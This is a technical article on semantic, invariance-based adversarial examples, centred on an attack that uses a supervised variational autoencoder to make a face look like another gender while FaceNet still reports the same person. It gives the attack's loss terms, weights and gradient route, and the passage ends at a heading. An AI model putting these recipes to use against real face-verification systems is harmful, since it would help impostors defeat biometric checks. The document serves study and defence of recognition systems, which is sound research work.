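# Semantic adversarial examples that change an attribute such as gender while a classifier reports the same identity

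## What changes in the image, and what stays the same in the network's answer?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known kind, the small-perturbation adversarial example, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition network changes its answer. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the attacker changes the picture so that people give a different answer about it, but the network still gives its original answer.

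The main example is an attack on FaceNet, a face recognition network, in *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The attack starts with a photograph of a man and uses a generative model, a network that produces images, to redraw the face step by step until people take it for a woman's. FaceNet still reports the same person for both pictures. The procedure also works from woman to man. FaceNet is the target network, the one under attack, written f1 in the literature. The people looking at the pictures are the oracle, f2, whose answer counts as correct. The attack succeeds when f2's answer changes but f1's stays the same.

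### How a face recogniser reaches its verdict

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) presents a network trained to turn a cropped picture of a face into 128 numbers, called an embedding. The network scales every embedding to length one, so all embeddings lie on a sphere and the squared distance between two of them runs from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite). To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system compares the distance between their embeddings with a fixed number, the match threshold. It reports "same person" if the distance is at or below the threshold, and it does this without keeping a list of known people.

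The distances mean something because of how the training works. It proceeds by triplets: an anchor photograph a, a second photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. Training penalises the network whenever this condition fails:

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The stranger's photograph must lie further from the anchor than the second photograph of the same person does, by a margin of 0.2. Schroff and colleagues used between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. Identity is the only label, so the embedding will reflect gender, age or hair only as far as they help to separate one real person from another.

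Schroff and colleagues set the threshold using Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the standard public test of whether two photographs show the same person. They divided the data into ten parts, chose the best threshold on nine and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. The threshold was 1.242 in nine of the rounds and 1.256 in the other, and accuracy reached 99.63%. On the sphere, a squared distance of 1.242 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees between two embeddings, while two random directions in 128 dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. An attacker can therefore change the embedding considerably and still get a "same person" result, as long as it stays within that angle.

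Schroff and colleagues define their threshold on squared distances, but Tang and colleagues describe their own figures as plain Euclidean distances and compare them with the same value, 1.242. If 1.242 is a squared distance, the equivalent plain distance is about 1.11, a slightly stricter limit. The attack tries to hold the plain distance to about 1.00, so an image that meets this target passes under either limit.

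A threshold can produce a false match, where images of two different people are judged to show the same person, or a false non-match, where two images of one person are judged to show different people. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an article from NIST, the US standards institute that tests biometric software, explains the trade-off with a phone lock. (NIST describes similarity scores, where higher means more alike, so the inequality is reversed, but the logic is the same.) A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also locks the owner out more often. The article suggests that a sensible setting for a phone might let a random stranger in once in 10,000 attempts. NIST's one-to-one comparison of more than 350 face recognition algorithms uses a much stricter default false match rate of one in a million, according to the trade news site Biometric Update.

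A one-in-a-million false match rate comes from comparing very many images of real people, none of whom was trying to match anyone else. NIST measures deliberate deception separately, with its own error rates. Tang and colleagues used the recogniser's distance score to search for a false match, and the one-in-a-million rate does little to predict whether such a search will succeed.

FaceNet outputs an embedding, whereas an ordinary image classifier outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. A digit classifier, for instance, produces ten probabilities, and its answer is the digit with the largest. Earlier deep face recognisers were trained as classifiers over a set of known people, but used the output of an inner layer to describe new faces, as Schroff and colleagues recount. An attacker who wants to preserve the network's answer must therefore keep the old class's probability high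 when attacking a classifier, but keep the new embedding close to the old one when attacking FaceNet.

A gender classifier has two classes, "male" and "female", and does not identify people. If it labels the altered picture "female" while FaceNet's output is "same person", the two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the networks perform different tasks. The contradiction requires a further premise, supplied by Tang and colleagues, that two images can show the same person only if they show the same gender. The claim that FaceNet has made a mistake depends on that premise, which is open to dispute.

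### What a generative model adds

To turn a man's face into a woman's, an attacker needs some means of changing a picture that leaves it a picture of a face. Tang and colleagues built theirs on the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an image. Strictly, the encoder produces a small cloud of possible codes, with a mean μ and a spread σ for each number, and the system draws one code from the cloud: z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. Training maximises

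E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term increases as the decoder reproduces the original image more accurately from its code. The second subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution q(z|x) moves away from p(z), a fixed bell-shaped distribution shared by all images.

The penalty makes the model useful for editing. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on generative models, compares the design with a plain autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder but no such penalty. A plain autoencoder reproduces its training images well, but a code picked at random usually decodes to nonsense because training hasn't organised the space between the codes of those images. The penalty pulls all the clouds towards one region and makes that region smooth, so a point between the codes of two faces usually decodes to a face as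 well. It also causes blur, because where the clouds of different images overlap, the decoder does best on average by drawing a mixture of them.

Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, show what such a space looks like for faces. They trained a variational autoencoder on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "male", "smiling" and "eyeglasses". Each colour image was 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and the autoencoder encoded it as a latent vector of 100 numbers. They encoded a photograph of a man and one of a woman, moved from one latent vector to the other in ten equal steps, and decoded the vector at each step. The decoded faces changed smoothly from the man to the woman.

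To isolate a single trait, they encoded 1,000 faces with glasses and 1,000 without, averaged the codes in each group, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the difference to another face's code put glasses on it, and the same method worked for smiles.

The autoencoder was trained without the labels, but a simple linear classifier using only the latent vector recovered the "male" label with 95% accuracy in the better of the two versions that Hou and colleagues tried. This means that a roughly flat boundary through the latent space separates the faces labelled male from the rest. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), a paper on editing generated faces, assumes that any two-way trait has a flat boundary in latent space, and that the trait flips when the latent vector crosses it.

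The latent space does not separate traits cleanly, however. When Hou and colleagues compared the directions for 13 of the CelebA labels, "attractive" correlated positively with make-up and negatively with "male", and "bald" correlated positively with grey hair. The latent space has absorbed these associations from the photographs and from the way people labelled them. A push towards "female" is therefore likely to change other features too, and people judging the result respond to the whole face.

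Variational autoencoders are one of several options. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random latent vectors into images, and the second network learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The basic design has no encoder, so it has no direct way to convert an existing photograph into a latent code. A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed process that gradually turns real images into noise. It then generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps.

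### Why not change the pixels directly?

In the usual small-perturbation attack, as Tang and colleagues describe it, the attacker computes the gradient of the target network's output, which records how much the output would shift if each pixel value rose slightly, and adds a small multiple of it to the image: x′ = x + ε∇f1(x). The gradient treats each of the image's 12,288 values separately, so the addition generally looks like faint, meaningless noise. Narrowing a jaw or lengthening hair requires thousands of pixels to change together in a particular pattern, and nothing in the method requires them to do so.

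When one latent number changes, the decoder alters many pixels at once, in a pattern it learned from real faces. The attack on FaceNet therefore passes the gradient from the pixels back through the decoder to the latent vector z. By the chain rule, the latent gradient is Jᵀ∇f1(x), where the matrix J contains the derivative of each pixel with respect to each latent number. If z has 100 numbers, the image can change in at most 100 independent directions at any point, out of 12,288 in pixel space, and moving along them changes features such as hair, jaw or apparent gender. This holds only while z stays in the region occupied by the latent vectors of real faces. The decoder's output deteriorates outside that region, so Tang and colleagues added a separate network to their supervised version of the autoencoder to keep z inside it.

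The woman's face does exist somewhere in pixel space, and it need not be far away. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch beside two altered copies. In one copy a pineapple has replaced the bird, and the other is the same goldfinch under random noise. Both copies are equally far from the original by a standard measure of pixel distance, although people can tell the two changes apart at a glance.

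### Whose answer counts

The oracle stands for this appeal to people. Tramèr and colleagues define it as a function that assigns every possible input its true label, or a "garbage" label if the input fits no class. They approximated it by showing altered digits to a group of people and accepting a new label when at least roughly 70% agreed on it. Tang and colleagues used thirty annotators, who had to judge both that the new picture showed a different gender and that it was a face. The second condition, like the garbage label, rules out images that fit no class. Without it, an attacker could claim success with a smear that FaceNet placed near the original.

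People cannot judge images at every step of the optimisation or supply gradients, so a gender classifier trained on CelebA, with 94.9% accuracy, replaces them as f2 while the attack runs. The classifier's predictions therefore guide the search, and people check only the finished images.

Much of the other evidence in this field comes from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Digits are easier for the oracle to label because nearly everyone can tell a 3 from an 8, and labelling them doesn't require judging whether two images show the same individual.

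### The names

Tang and colleagues took their terms from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. Here, "positive" means the class of the original image. Their new attack changes a 3 into an 8 that the classifier still labels a 3, which is a false positive and so a Type I attack. The familiar attack is Type II because it produces a false negative, in which the classifier labels the image an 8 although anyone would still read it as a 3.

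| | People's answer | Network's answer | Error | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I attack | changes | stays the same | false positive | invariance-based; the network is over-stable or under-sensitive |
| Type II attack | stays the same | changes | false negative | sensitivity-based; the network is over-sensitive |

Whether an adversarial example is Type I or Type II depends on the image the attacker started from, so the final image alone isn't enough to tell. An 8 that a classifier reads as a 3 is Type I if someone made it from a 3, and Type II if someone made it by adding noise to an 8. Tang and colleagues anticipate the objection that the two attacks are therefore interchangeable, and reply that the Type II attack has to start from another image, a genuine 8.

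The statistical terms fit faces more naturally, because "same person" is the obvious positive verdict and a successful Type I attack produces a false match. But "Type I attack" and "false match" are not synonyms. An attacker can also produce a false match by adding faint noise that moves the embedding of one person's photograph towards another person's, and the picture then looks the same as before.

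Both kinds of error matter because a classifier can be immune to one and still be useless. Tang and colleagues offer an extreme case, a classifier that answers "positive" to every input. No small perturbation can change its answer, so it has perfect resistance to Type II attacks. A face recogniser with its threshold set at 4, the largest possible squared distance, would behave the same way, because it would accept every pair of faces as a match.

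"Semantic adversarial example" is a looser term. It fits the altered face well enough, since the edit changes what the picture means to a viewer. But other authors use it for the opposite outcome, where editing a visible trait such as hair colour or glasses makes the network change its answer.

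## How does this differ from a small pixel perturbation?

Tang and colleagues write the conditions for the two kinds of adversarial example as mirror images of each other. In both, the target network and the oracle agree on the starting image x and disagree on the altered image x′:

Small perturbation: f1(x′) ≠ f1(x), while f2(x′) = f2(x)

Invariance-based: f1(x′) = f1(x), while f2(x′) ≠ f2(x)

### What a norm bound is for

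Earlier definitions of an adversarial example left out f2 and required only that f1's output change while some distance between x and x′ stayed below a small limit ε. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) added the oracle f2 explicitly in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*. Their analysis shows that a norm bound, a limit on the size of a pixel change, stands in for the condition f2(x′) = f2(x). An attack algorithm can always compute that size.

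The substitution assumes that the oracle's judgement, f2, is continuous almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues split f2 into g2, which extracts the features that matter for the task, and c2, which turns those features into a label. Somebody reading a handwritten 0 ignores the background pixels, so g2 leaves them out. If the assumption holds, a small enough change in g2(x) doesn't change the label, except at a set of points with probability zero, and the separate condition on f2 becomes redundant. Most attacks, however, measure distance in raw pixels rather than in the features g2 extracts.

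Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. A pixel norm is therefore a rough substitute for the oracle, and it is safest when ε is very small.

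For an invariance-based example the oracle's answer has to change, and a large pixel distance doesn't establish that it has. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a similar attack, which sets a minimum distance and lowers the network's error on the original label so that its answer doesn't change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the target network kept every label, but the accuracy of a second network, which Borji used as a substitute for human viewers, fell to 48.5%. A pilot with five people gave results in the same direction. Random noise of exactly the same size cut the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%, so distance alone is a poor guide to what a viewer can still recognise.

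Borji's images also differ from the altered face because they become coloured noise that people can't identify. The oracle of Tramèr and colleagues would label them "garbage".

The invariance-based definition needs no upper limit on distance either, but Tramèr and colleagues add one to test defences that guarantee a constant output within ε. They found that this guarantee can itself cause errors, because a change within ε sometimes changes the true class. Changing only 20 of 784 pixels turns one of their digits from a 3 into a 5. Size therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of adversarial example when distance is measured with pixel norms. It would do so only if every change smaller than ε left the oracle's label the same, so that invariance-based examples existed only beyond ε.

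The equation f1(x′) = f1(x) can also mean several things. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish between images that produce the same activations at some inner layer, the same scores for all classes, or only the same top label. Identical activations guarantee identical scores, and identical scores guarantee an identical label, but the reverse is not true in either case. For FaceNet, the strict reading would require an identical embedding, whereas Tang and colleagues require only the same decision.

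### Unnecessary and missing features

To explain why a network might fail in both ways, Tang and colleagues imagine data with three features, x(1), x(2) and x(3). The oracle classifies by x(1) and x(2). A network trained on samples of the data classifies them all correctly using x(1) and x(3), which is possible only if x(3) happens to separate those samples as well as x(2) would. They call x(3) an unnecessary feature, because only the network uses it, and x(2) a missing feature, because only the oracle uses it.

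Suppose, for example, that the oracle classifies a point as positive when x(1) + x(2) is above zero, the network does so when x(1) + x(3) is above zero, and x(2) equals x(3) in every training sample. The network and the oracle then agree on all the training data, including the point (1, 1, 1), where both sums are 2.

- Changing x(3) from 1 to −2 takes the network's sum to −1 and leaves the oracle's at 2. The network's answer flips and the oracle's stays the same, as in a small-perturbation attack.
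- Changing x(2) from 1 to −2 takes the oracle's sum to −1 and leaves the network's at 2. This is a Type I attack.

Both moves have length 3. The oracle overlooks the change in x(3) because it doesn't use that feature, however large the change is.

Wang and colleagues had already proved that a classifier can lose guaranteed robustness because of a single unnecessary feature, but their theorems cover only over-sensitivity. Tang and colleagues add that small-perturbation examples are made by varying x(3), so retraining on them can't make a network learn the missing feature, x(2). They also suspect that removing unnecessary features as a defence could make the Type I attack easier.

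They admit that features in real data overlap and don't line up with separate axes as in this example. Their other example shows that this difference matters.

### A calculation on two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre but different radii, and the network must classify which sphere the point is on. The correct answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so a formula can serve as the oracle, with no need for human annotators.

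Gilmer and colleagues studied small perturbations. One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points in 500 dimensions, but when they searched along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also studied a simpler network that multiplies the input by a matrix W, squares each result and adds the squares up:

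f1(x) = w · Σ (Wx)² + b

A singular value decomposition splits W into a rotation, a stretch by a factor s_i along each axis, and another rotation. If z stands for the input after the rotation that comes first, the score becomes w Σ s_i² z_i² + b. Dividing by −b, which is positive, gives

f1(x) = Σ α_i z_i² − 1, with α_i = w s_i² / (−b)

A positive score indicates the outer sphere. Rotation preserves length, so z lies on the same sphere as x. Each α_i is the network's weight for one direction.

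Tang and colleagues trained such a network in 100 dimensions, with radii of 0.8 and 1.0 and only 90 hidden units. With 90 rows, W can stretch at most 90 directions, so at least ten of the weights α_i are zero and the score doesn't depend on those coordinates. After 64 million training samples, the error rate on 100,000 random test points was below 1 in 10,000.

A network can do this well with ten directions missing because random points in many dimensions spread their length evenly. On average, 90% of a point's squared length lies in the 90 directions that the network uses. The squared length in those directions averages about 0.58 for a point on the inner sphere and 0.90 for one on the outer, and random points rarely stray far enough from these averages for the network to confuse the two spheres. The effect grows with dimension. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions a network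 of this form could ignore 62% of its input and still have an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

An attacker doesn't have to pick typical points. Starting from a point on the inner sphere, Tang and colleagues keep the 90 used coordinates as they are, which fixes the score, and set each of the ten unused ones to

√((1 − 0.8²)/10) = √0.036 ≈ 0.190

The new point is supposed to lie on the outer sphere. The formula is slightly wrong, though, because it forgets that the ten coordinates had some length to begin with. Call their original squared length r². The used coordinates then have squared length 0.64 − r², and adding ten times 0.036 brings the total to 1 − r². That equals 1 only if all ten unused coordinates were zero at the start. The correct value for each is

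√((0.36 + r²)/10)

For a typical point, r² is a tenth of 0.64, or 0.064, and the correct value is about 0.206. The printed formula gives a radius of √0.936, about 0.967, which is on neither sphere but closer to the outer one.

The slip doesn't damage the argument, because the attacker can choose any larger value without changing the score. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use the same method in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, multiplying the unused coordinates by a common factor that brings the total length exactly to the outer radius. For the typical point in Tang's example, the factor is about 2.6 and the point moves a distance of 0.40. Moving straight outwards would take only 0.20, but it would also change the used coordinates and therefore the network's score.

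### Along the gradient and across it

The two attacks can also be told apart by direction. For a short step δ, a network's output changes by approximately the dot product of δ with the gradient:

f1(x + δ) ≈ f1(x) + ∇f1(x) · δ

A small-perturbation attack is designed to change the output as much as possible with as short a step as possible. For a given length, the step parallel to the gradient changes the output most. If the norm bound limits each pixel separately, the best step moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. That step isn't exactly parallel to the gradient, but much of it still lies along the gradient.

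Keeping the output constant requires the dot product to be zero. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, give the general argument. Take any smooth path γ(t) inside a level set, the set of all inputs to which the network gives the same output c. Then f1(γ(t)) = c at every t. The derivative of a constant is zero, so by the chain rule

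∇f1(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0

The path is perpendicular to the gradient at every point. In a d-dimensional space, this leaves d − 1 independent directions wherever the gradient isn't zero.

In the three-feature example, the network's gradient is (1, 0, 1), and the Type I move along x(2) is perpendicular to it. A small-perturbation attack would move against the gradient, lowering x(1) and x(3) together. From (1, 1, 1), this flips the network's answer after a distance of about 1.4, compared with 2 for a move along x(3) alone. The shorter route also changes x(1), which the oracle uses, but the network's sum falls twice as fast as the oracle's, so the network's answer changes before the oracle's does.

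In an image of 12,288 numbers, almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, which is why random noise usually doesn't change a network's answer. But random noise doesn't change a person's apparent gender either. A Type I attack has to find one of these directions that changes something meaningful to people.

Balasubramanian and colleagues find theirs by aiming at a second image. They take the difference Δ between the target image and the current one, compute the gradient g of the network's classification error, and remove the part of Δ that lies along g:

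Δ − g (Δ · g)/‖g‖²

The method takes a step in the remaining direction, then repeats the process. Because level sets curve, each step drifts slightly off the level set, so each includes a small correction along the gradient to restore the network's confidence. This method turned a photograph of a goose into what looks like a Scottish terrier, while a standard image classifier still labeled it "goose" with high confidence.

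Tang and colleagues propose a similar projection for the spheres, using the outward direction in place of a target image. The projection has to be onto the plane perpendicular to the gradient, although they describe it as onto the surface ∇f1(x) = 0, which read literally is the set of points where the gradient vanishes. If the network weights all 90 used directions equally, projecting the outward direction onto that plane removes the used coordinates and leaves only the unused ones, so the attack reproduces the rescaling by Jacobsen and colleagues.

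When a network has several outputs, there are fewer directions in which the input can change without changing any of them. FaceNet's embedding has 128 numbers, of which 127 can vary independently because the vector's length is always one. Holding all of them fixed would still leave more than 12,000 directions in pixel space. But the latent vector in the autoencoder of Hou and colleagues has only 100 numbers, and 127 constraints on 100 numbers generally leave no direction free. An attack through such a decoder will therefore generally change the embedding, and has to keep that change within the match threshold.

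### One failure or two?

The sphere network complicates the pairing of unnecessary features with small perturbations and missing features with Type I attacks. Tang and colleagues say that small-perturbation examples are hard to generate for their network with 90 hidden units. But by Gilmer and colleagues' criterion, the network must make errors that can be reached by moving along the outer sphere. With radii of 0.8 and 1.0, it classifies every point correctly only if each weight α_i lies between 1 and about 1.56. Ten of the weights are zero, so points on the outer sphere that lie far enough along those directions get a score below zero and are misclassified.

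Jacobsen and colleagues ran a perturbation attack and an invariance-based attack in their 2019 paper, on a classifier that ignored 10 of 500 dimensions and was almost perfectly accurate on test data. The perturbation attack shrank the used coordinates of a point on the outer sphere and enlarged the unused ones, so the point stayed on the outer sphere but the classifier assigned it to the inner one. This attack failed from the inner sphere, because the used coordinates of an inner point can never have a large enough norm to cross the classifier's boundary. The invariance-based attack worked only from the inner sphere.

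So the same ten missing directions account for both attacks. But the classifier also has an unnecessary feature, the share of a point's length that falls in the directions it uses. Whether a defect counts as a missing or an unnecessary feature therefore depends on the coordinates chosen to describe the input. This is hard to see in the three-feature example because each attack moves along a single axis.

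Both attacks also end at a point on the outer sphere that the classifier assigns to the inner sphere. Jacobsen and colleagues generalize this in their 2018 paper. With no limit on distance, any misclassified image x* is a perturbation-based example relative to a correctly classified image x1 of its own true class, and an invariance-based example relative to a correctly classified image x2 of the class the network assigns it.

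A single point on Tang's spheres can illustrate this. Suppose the network's boundary lies halfway between the typical lengths of the used coordinates, at about 0.854. Take a typical outer point, whose used part has length 0.95 and whose unused part has length 0.32, and the inner point on the same radius, with lengths of 0.76 and 0.25. The network and the oracle classify both points correctly. A third point, whose two parts have the same directions but lengths of 0.85 and 0.53, lies on the outer sphere, but the network classifies it as inner. It is 0.23 away from the outer point and 0.29 away from the inner point. It is a perturbation-based example if the attacker started from the outer point, and an invariance-based example if the attacker started from the inner point.

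Tramèr and colleagues call the attack "trivial" when only the final label has to stay the same and the change can be of any size. Given an image of an 8, the attacker can look for any unmodified image of a different digit that the network misreads as an 8. The digit classifier that Tang and colleagues attacked had an error rate of 2.73%, so about 273 of 10,000 test images would already work as examples of this kind.

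A limit on distance excludes most of these cases. So does reading "the same answer" as identical scores for every class, since an ordinary misread digit is unlikely to reproduce all of another digit's scores exactly. The invariance-based definition in the 2018 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues allows that reading. Their 2019 definition also requires that an algorithm create x* from x. In spirit, this excludes unaltered images, but an algorithm that looks up a stored image for each x would satisfy the wording.

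Tang and colleagues reply that a noise attack "requires another example", a genuine 8 in place of the original 3. This doesn't follow from their definition, which sets x′ = 𝒜(x) for some procedure 𝒜 and allows 𝒜 to store a genuine 8. Their own procedure also uses more than the 3, since its decoder learned to draw an 8 from the 8s among its thousands of training digits.

Excluding methods that use a second image would also exclude much of the later work. The algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues first looks for the nearest training image of another class. The method of Balasubramanian and colleagues requires a target image and produces a result almost indistinguishable from it, so the terrier that the network calls a goose is also a small-perturbation example made from a photograph of a terrier.

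The two attacks test different things. Adding noise to a photograph of a terrier until the network classifies it as a goose shows that the network is unstable near that photograph. Starting with a goose and gradually turning it into a dog, while the classification stays the same, shows that the network is insensitive to a change across a whole series of images. The noise attack doesn't test for this. The starting point also matters in practice. Someone who tested the sphere classifier by perturbing only inner points would conclude that it had no weakness.

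A network's sensitivity to small perturbations doesn't determine how invariant it is to larger changes. Jacobsen and colleagues point this out in their 2019 paper for a network that only multiplies its input by a matrix. Its sensitivity depends on the direction that the matrix stretches most, and its invariance depends on the directions that the matrix shrinks to little or nothing. Reducing the largest stretch doesn't necessarily make the network respond more to changes in the directions that the matrix shrinks.

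The objection that these examples are trivial is also weaker for faces than for digits. If a network classifies a 3 as an 8, that 3 serves as a Type I example for every 8 it classifies correctly. FaceNet instead compares a face with a particular photograph, so an attacker looking for an existing example for a given man would have to find a photograph of a woman that matched his. At a false match rate of one in a million, that would take about a million photographs on average, and more if the recogniser falsely matches a man with a woman less often than it falsely matches two men.

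## How does a variational autoencoder change the gender and hold the identity score?

Tang and colleagues split the attack into a training phase and a search. In training, they build a supervised variational autoencoder (SVAE), which is a variational autoencoder with an extra classifier that predicts a label, such as "male" or "female", from the latent vector z. In the search, they encode one photograph and change its z in small steps until the SVAE's classifier predicts the other gender, while a term in the loss limits how far FaceNet's embedding moves. Training doesn't involve FaceNet, so an attacker can reuse one SVAE against several target networks. But the search needs the target network's gradients, which generally means having a copy of the network.

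### A latent vector that contains the label

An ordinary variational autoencoder models the probability of an image. The SVAE models the probability of an image x together with its label y:

p(x, y) = ∫ p(x, y|z) p(z) dz

Training should make this probability high for the labelled photographs in the training set. But the integral runs over every possible latent vector, and it is impractical to compute when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling had the same problem when modelling images without labels, so they maximised a lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the log probability. Tang and colleagues extend that bound to include the label.

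The derivation starts from any distribution q(z) over latent vectors and measures its divergence from p(z|x, y), the distribution of codes that could have produced this image with this label:

KL[q(z) ‖ p(z|x, y)] = E[log q(z) − log p(z|x, y)]

E stands for the average over z drawn from q. Bayes' rule gives p(z|x, y) = p(x, y|z) p(z) / p(x, y). Substituting this and rearranging,

log p(x, y) = E[log p(x, y|z)] − KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] + KL[q(z) ‖ p(z|x, y)]

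Nobody can compute the last divergence, but a divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. The first term splits into log p(y|z) + log p(x|y, z). Tang and colleagues then replace p(x|y, z) with p(x|z), on the grounds that z already contains the label. They also let q depend on the image, as the output of the encoder:

log p(x, y) ≥ −KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] + E[log p(y|z)] + E[log p(x|z)]

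The first and third terms, closeness to the standard Gaussian p(z) and accurate reconstruction, come from the ordinary variational autoencoder. The divergence in the first term is ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), where μ and σ are the encoder's means and standard deviations. It is zero only when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. The second term is new and rewards the classifier for predicting the label from z. If the classifier gives the correct gender a probability of 0.8, the term is log 0.8, or about −0.22.

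Replacing p(x|y, z) with p(x|z) assumes that the label gives no further information about the image once z is known. This holds for the decoder because z is its only input. Other generative models feed the label to the decoder separately and leave z to describe style, so an attacker could change the gender by switching the label. The SVAE's decoder doesn't receive the label, so z has to encode gender, and the gradient of the label loss with respect to z gives the direction in which to move z. Tang and colleagues also appeal to the theory of Wang and colleagues, in which a classifier's judgement depends on distances between extracted features. The latent space is meant to supply those features.

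An autoencoder may learn to encode gender largely without supervision. A linear classifier predicted the "male" label from the codes of Hou and colleagues' unsupervised autoencoder about as accurately as the SVAE's own classifier predicts gender. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that an attacker could train a plain autoencoder first and fit the classifier afterwards.

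The objective doesn't force the classifier and the decoder to use the same parts of z. An encoder could in principle store gender twice, in some numbers that the classifier uses and in others that the decoder uses. Changing only the first set would then flip the predicted label without altering the face. The Gaussian term discourages this duplication, because every latent number that varies with the image adds to the divergence, but it doesn't rule it out. This matters for the attack because the classifier that guides it takes z as input, not the decoded picture.

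### Training in two stages

In the first stage, Tang and colleagues train the encoder, the decoder and the classifier together. For each batch of labelled images, the encoder computes μ and σ, the system samples z = μ + σε, the classifier predicts the label from z, and the decoder reconstructs the image. Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, then updates all three networks with a learning rate of 0.0002.

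The form μ + σε allows the encoder to learn. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes it as a change of variables that moves the randomness into ε, whose distribution depends on neither the image nor the encoder's parameters. For a given draw of ε, z is a differentiable function of μ and σ, so the gradients of the label loss and the reconstruction loss can pass back through the sample into the encoder. Training then adjusts the encoder's codes to make gender easier to predict. Kingma and Welling showed that the resulting estimate of the bound is unbiased, though noisy because the images and ε are both drawn at random.

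The second stage leaves these three networks unchanged and trains a fourth, the discriminator f_dis. It takes a latent vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its training data consist of codes that the encoder produces from real images, z_real, and vectors drawn at random from the standard Gaussian, z_random. Training maximises

E[f_dis(z_real)] + E[1 − f_dis(z_random)]

so the output should be high for codes of real images and low for the rest. During its own training the gender classifier received only codes of real images, and its predictions elsewhere may be wrong. A search that followed its gradient without restraint could end at a vector that the classifier confidently labels "female" but that decodes to a smear. The discriminator's output gives the search a penalty for leaving the region of real codes.

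The discriminator partly conflicts with the Gaussian term. If the codes of all the training images together matched the standard Gaussian perfectly, the objective above would equal 1 regardless of the discriminator's outputs, and the discriminator would learn nothing. It is useful only because the match is imperfect and random vectors sometimes fall where real codes are rare.

As printed, the objective also lacks the logarithms usual in a GAN. Without them, the discriminator's ideal output is 1 wherever real codes are denser than random ones and 0 everywhere else, rather than changing gradually with their relative density. This leaves the search no slope to follow. A real network won't reach this ideal exactly, so some slope remains, but training the discriminator for longer could make that slope less useful.

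### The attack loss

Once the networks are trained, the attack changes only z. Tang and colleagues first define a loss for an easier task, turning an image into one of another class without regard to the target network:

J_IT = −log f2(y′|z) + α(1 − f_dis(z)) + γ‖z‖

Here y′ is the new label, and f2(y′|z) is the probability that the SVAE's classifier gives it. The other two terms are the discriminator's penalty and a penalty on the length of z, which keeps z from moving far from the centre of the Gaussian. Minimising this loss turned each digit into the next one, with 9 becoming 0, and turned male faces into female ones and female faces into male ones. Tang and colleagues write that the original and generated faces "could be regarded as different persons".

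The full attack adds the target network's loss, J1, with a weight k:

J_SA = J_IT + k J1

For a classifier, J1 is the cross-entropy for the original label y, −log f1(y|x′), which is small as long as the network still gives that label a high probability. For a face recogniser, J1 is the distance between embeddings, ‖f1(x′) − f1(x)‖, where x is the original photograph and x′ is the decoded picture. The decoder never reproduces a photograph exactly, so this distance is generally above zero before the gender has changed at all, and the autoencoder's blur leaves a smaller margin below the match threshold.

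For an attack on FaceNet, the four terms have very different sizes:

| Term | Weight | Typical contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gender loss, −log f2(y′\|z) | 1 | 4.6 when the new gender has a probability of 1%; 0.001 at 99.9% |
| Discriminator penalty | α = 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| Length of z | γ = 0.0001 | about 0.001 for a typical Gaussian vector of 100 numbers |
| Embedding distance | k, at most 0.001 | at most 0.002 |

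The limit in the last row holds because Schroff and colleagues' embeddings all have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart.

The distance term can help preserve the identity score even though it adds only 0.002 to the loss while the gender term adds several units, because the direction of the search depends on the slope of each term. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the classifier's raw score for the new gender has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that gender. This size falls from 0.99 when p is 0.01 to 0.001 when p is 0.999. Once the gender term's slope is that small, a distance term with a weight of 0.001 can affect where z goes. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the search keeps moving when all the slopes are small.

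The gradient of the distance reaches z through the decoder, whereas the gender gradient goes from f2 to z without passing through the image.

### The adaptive weight

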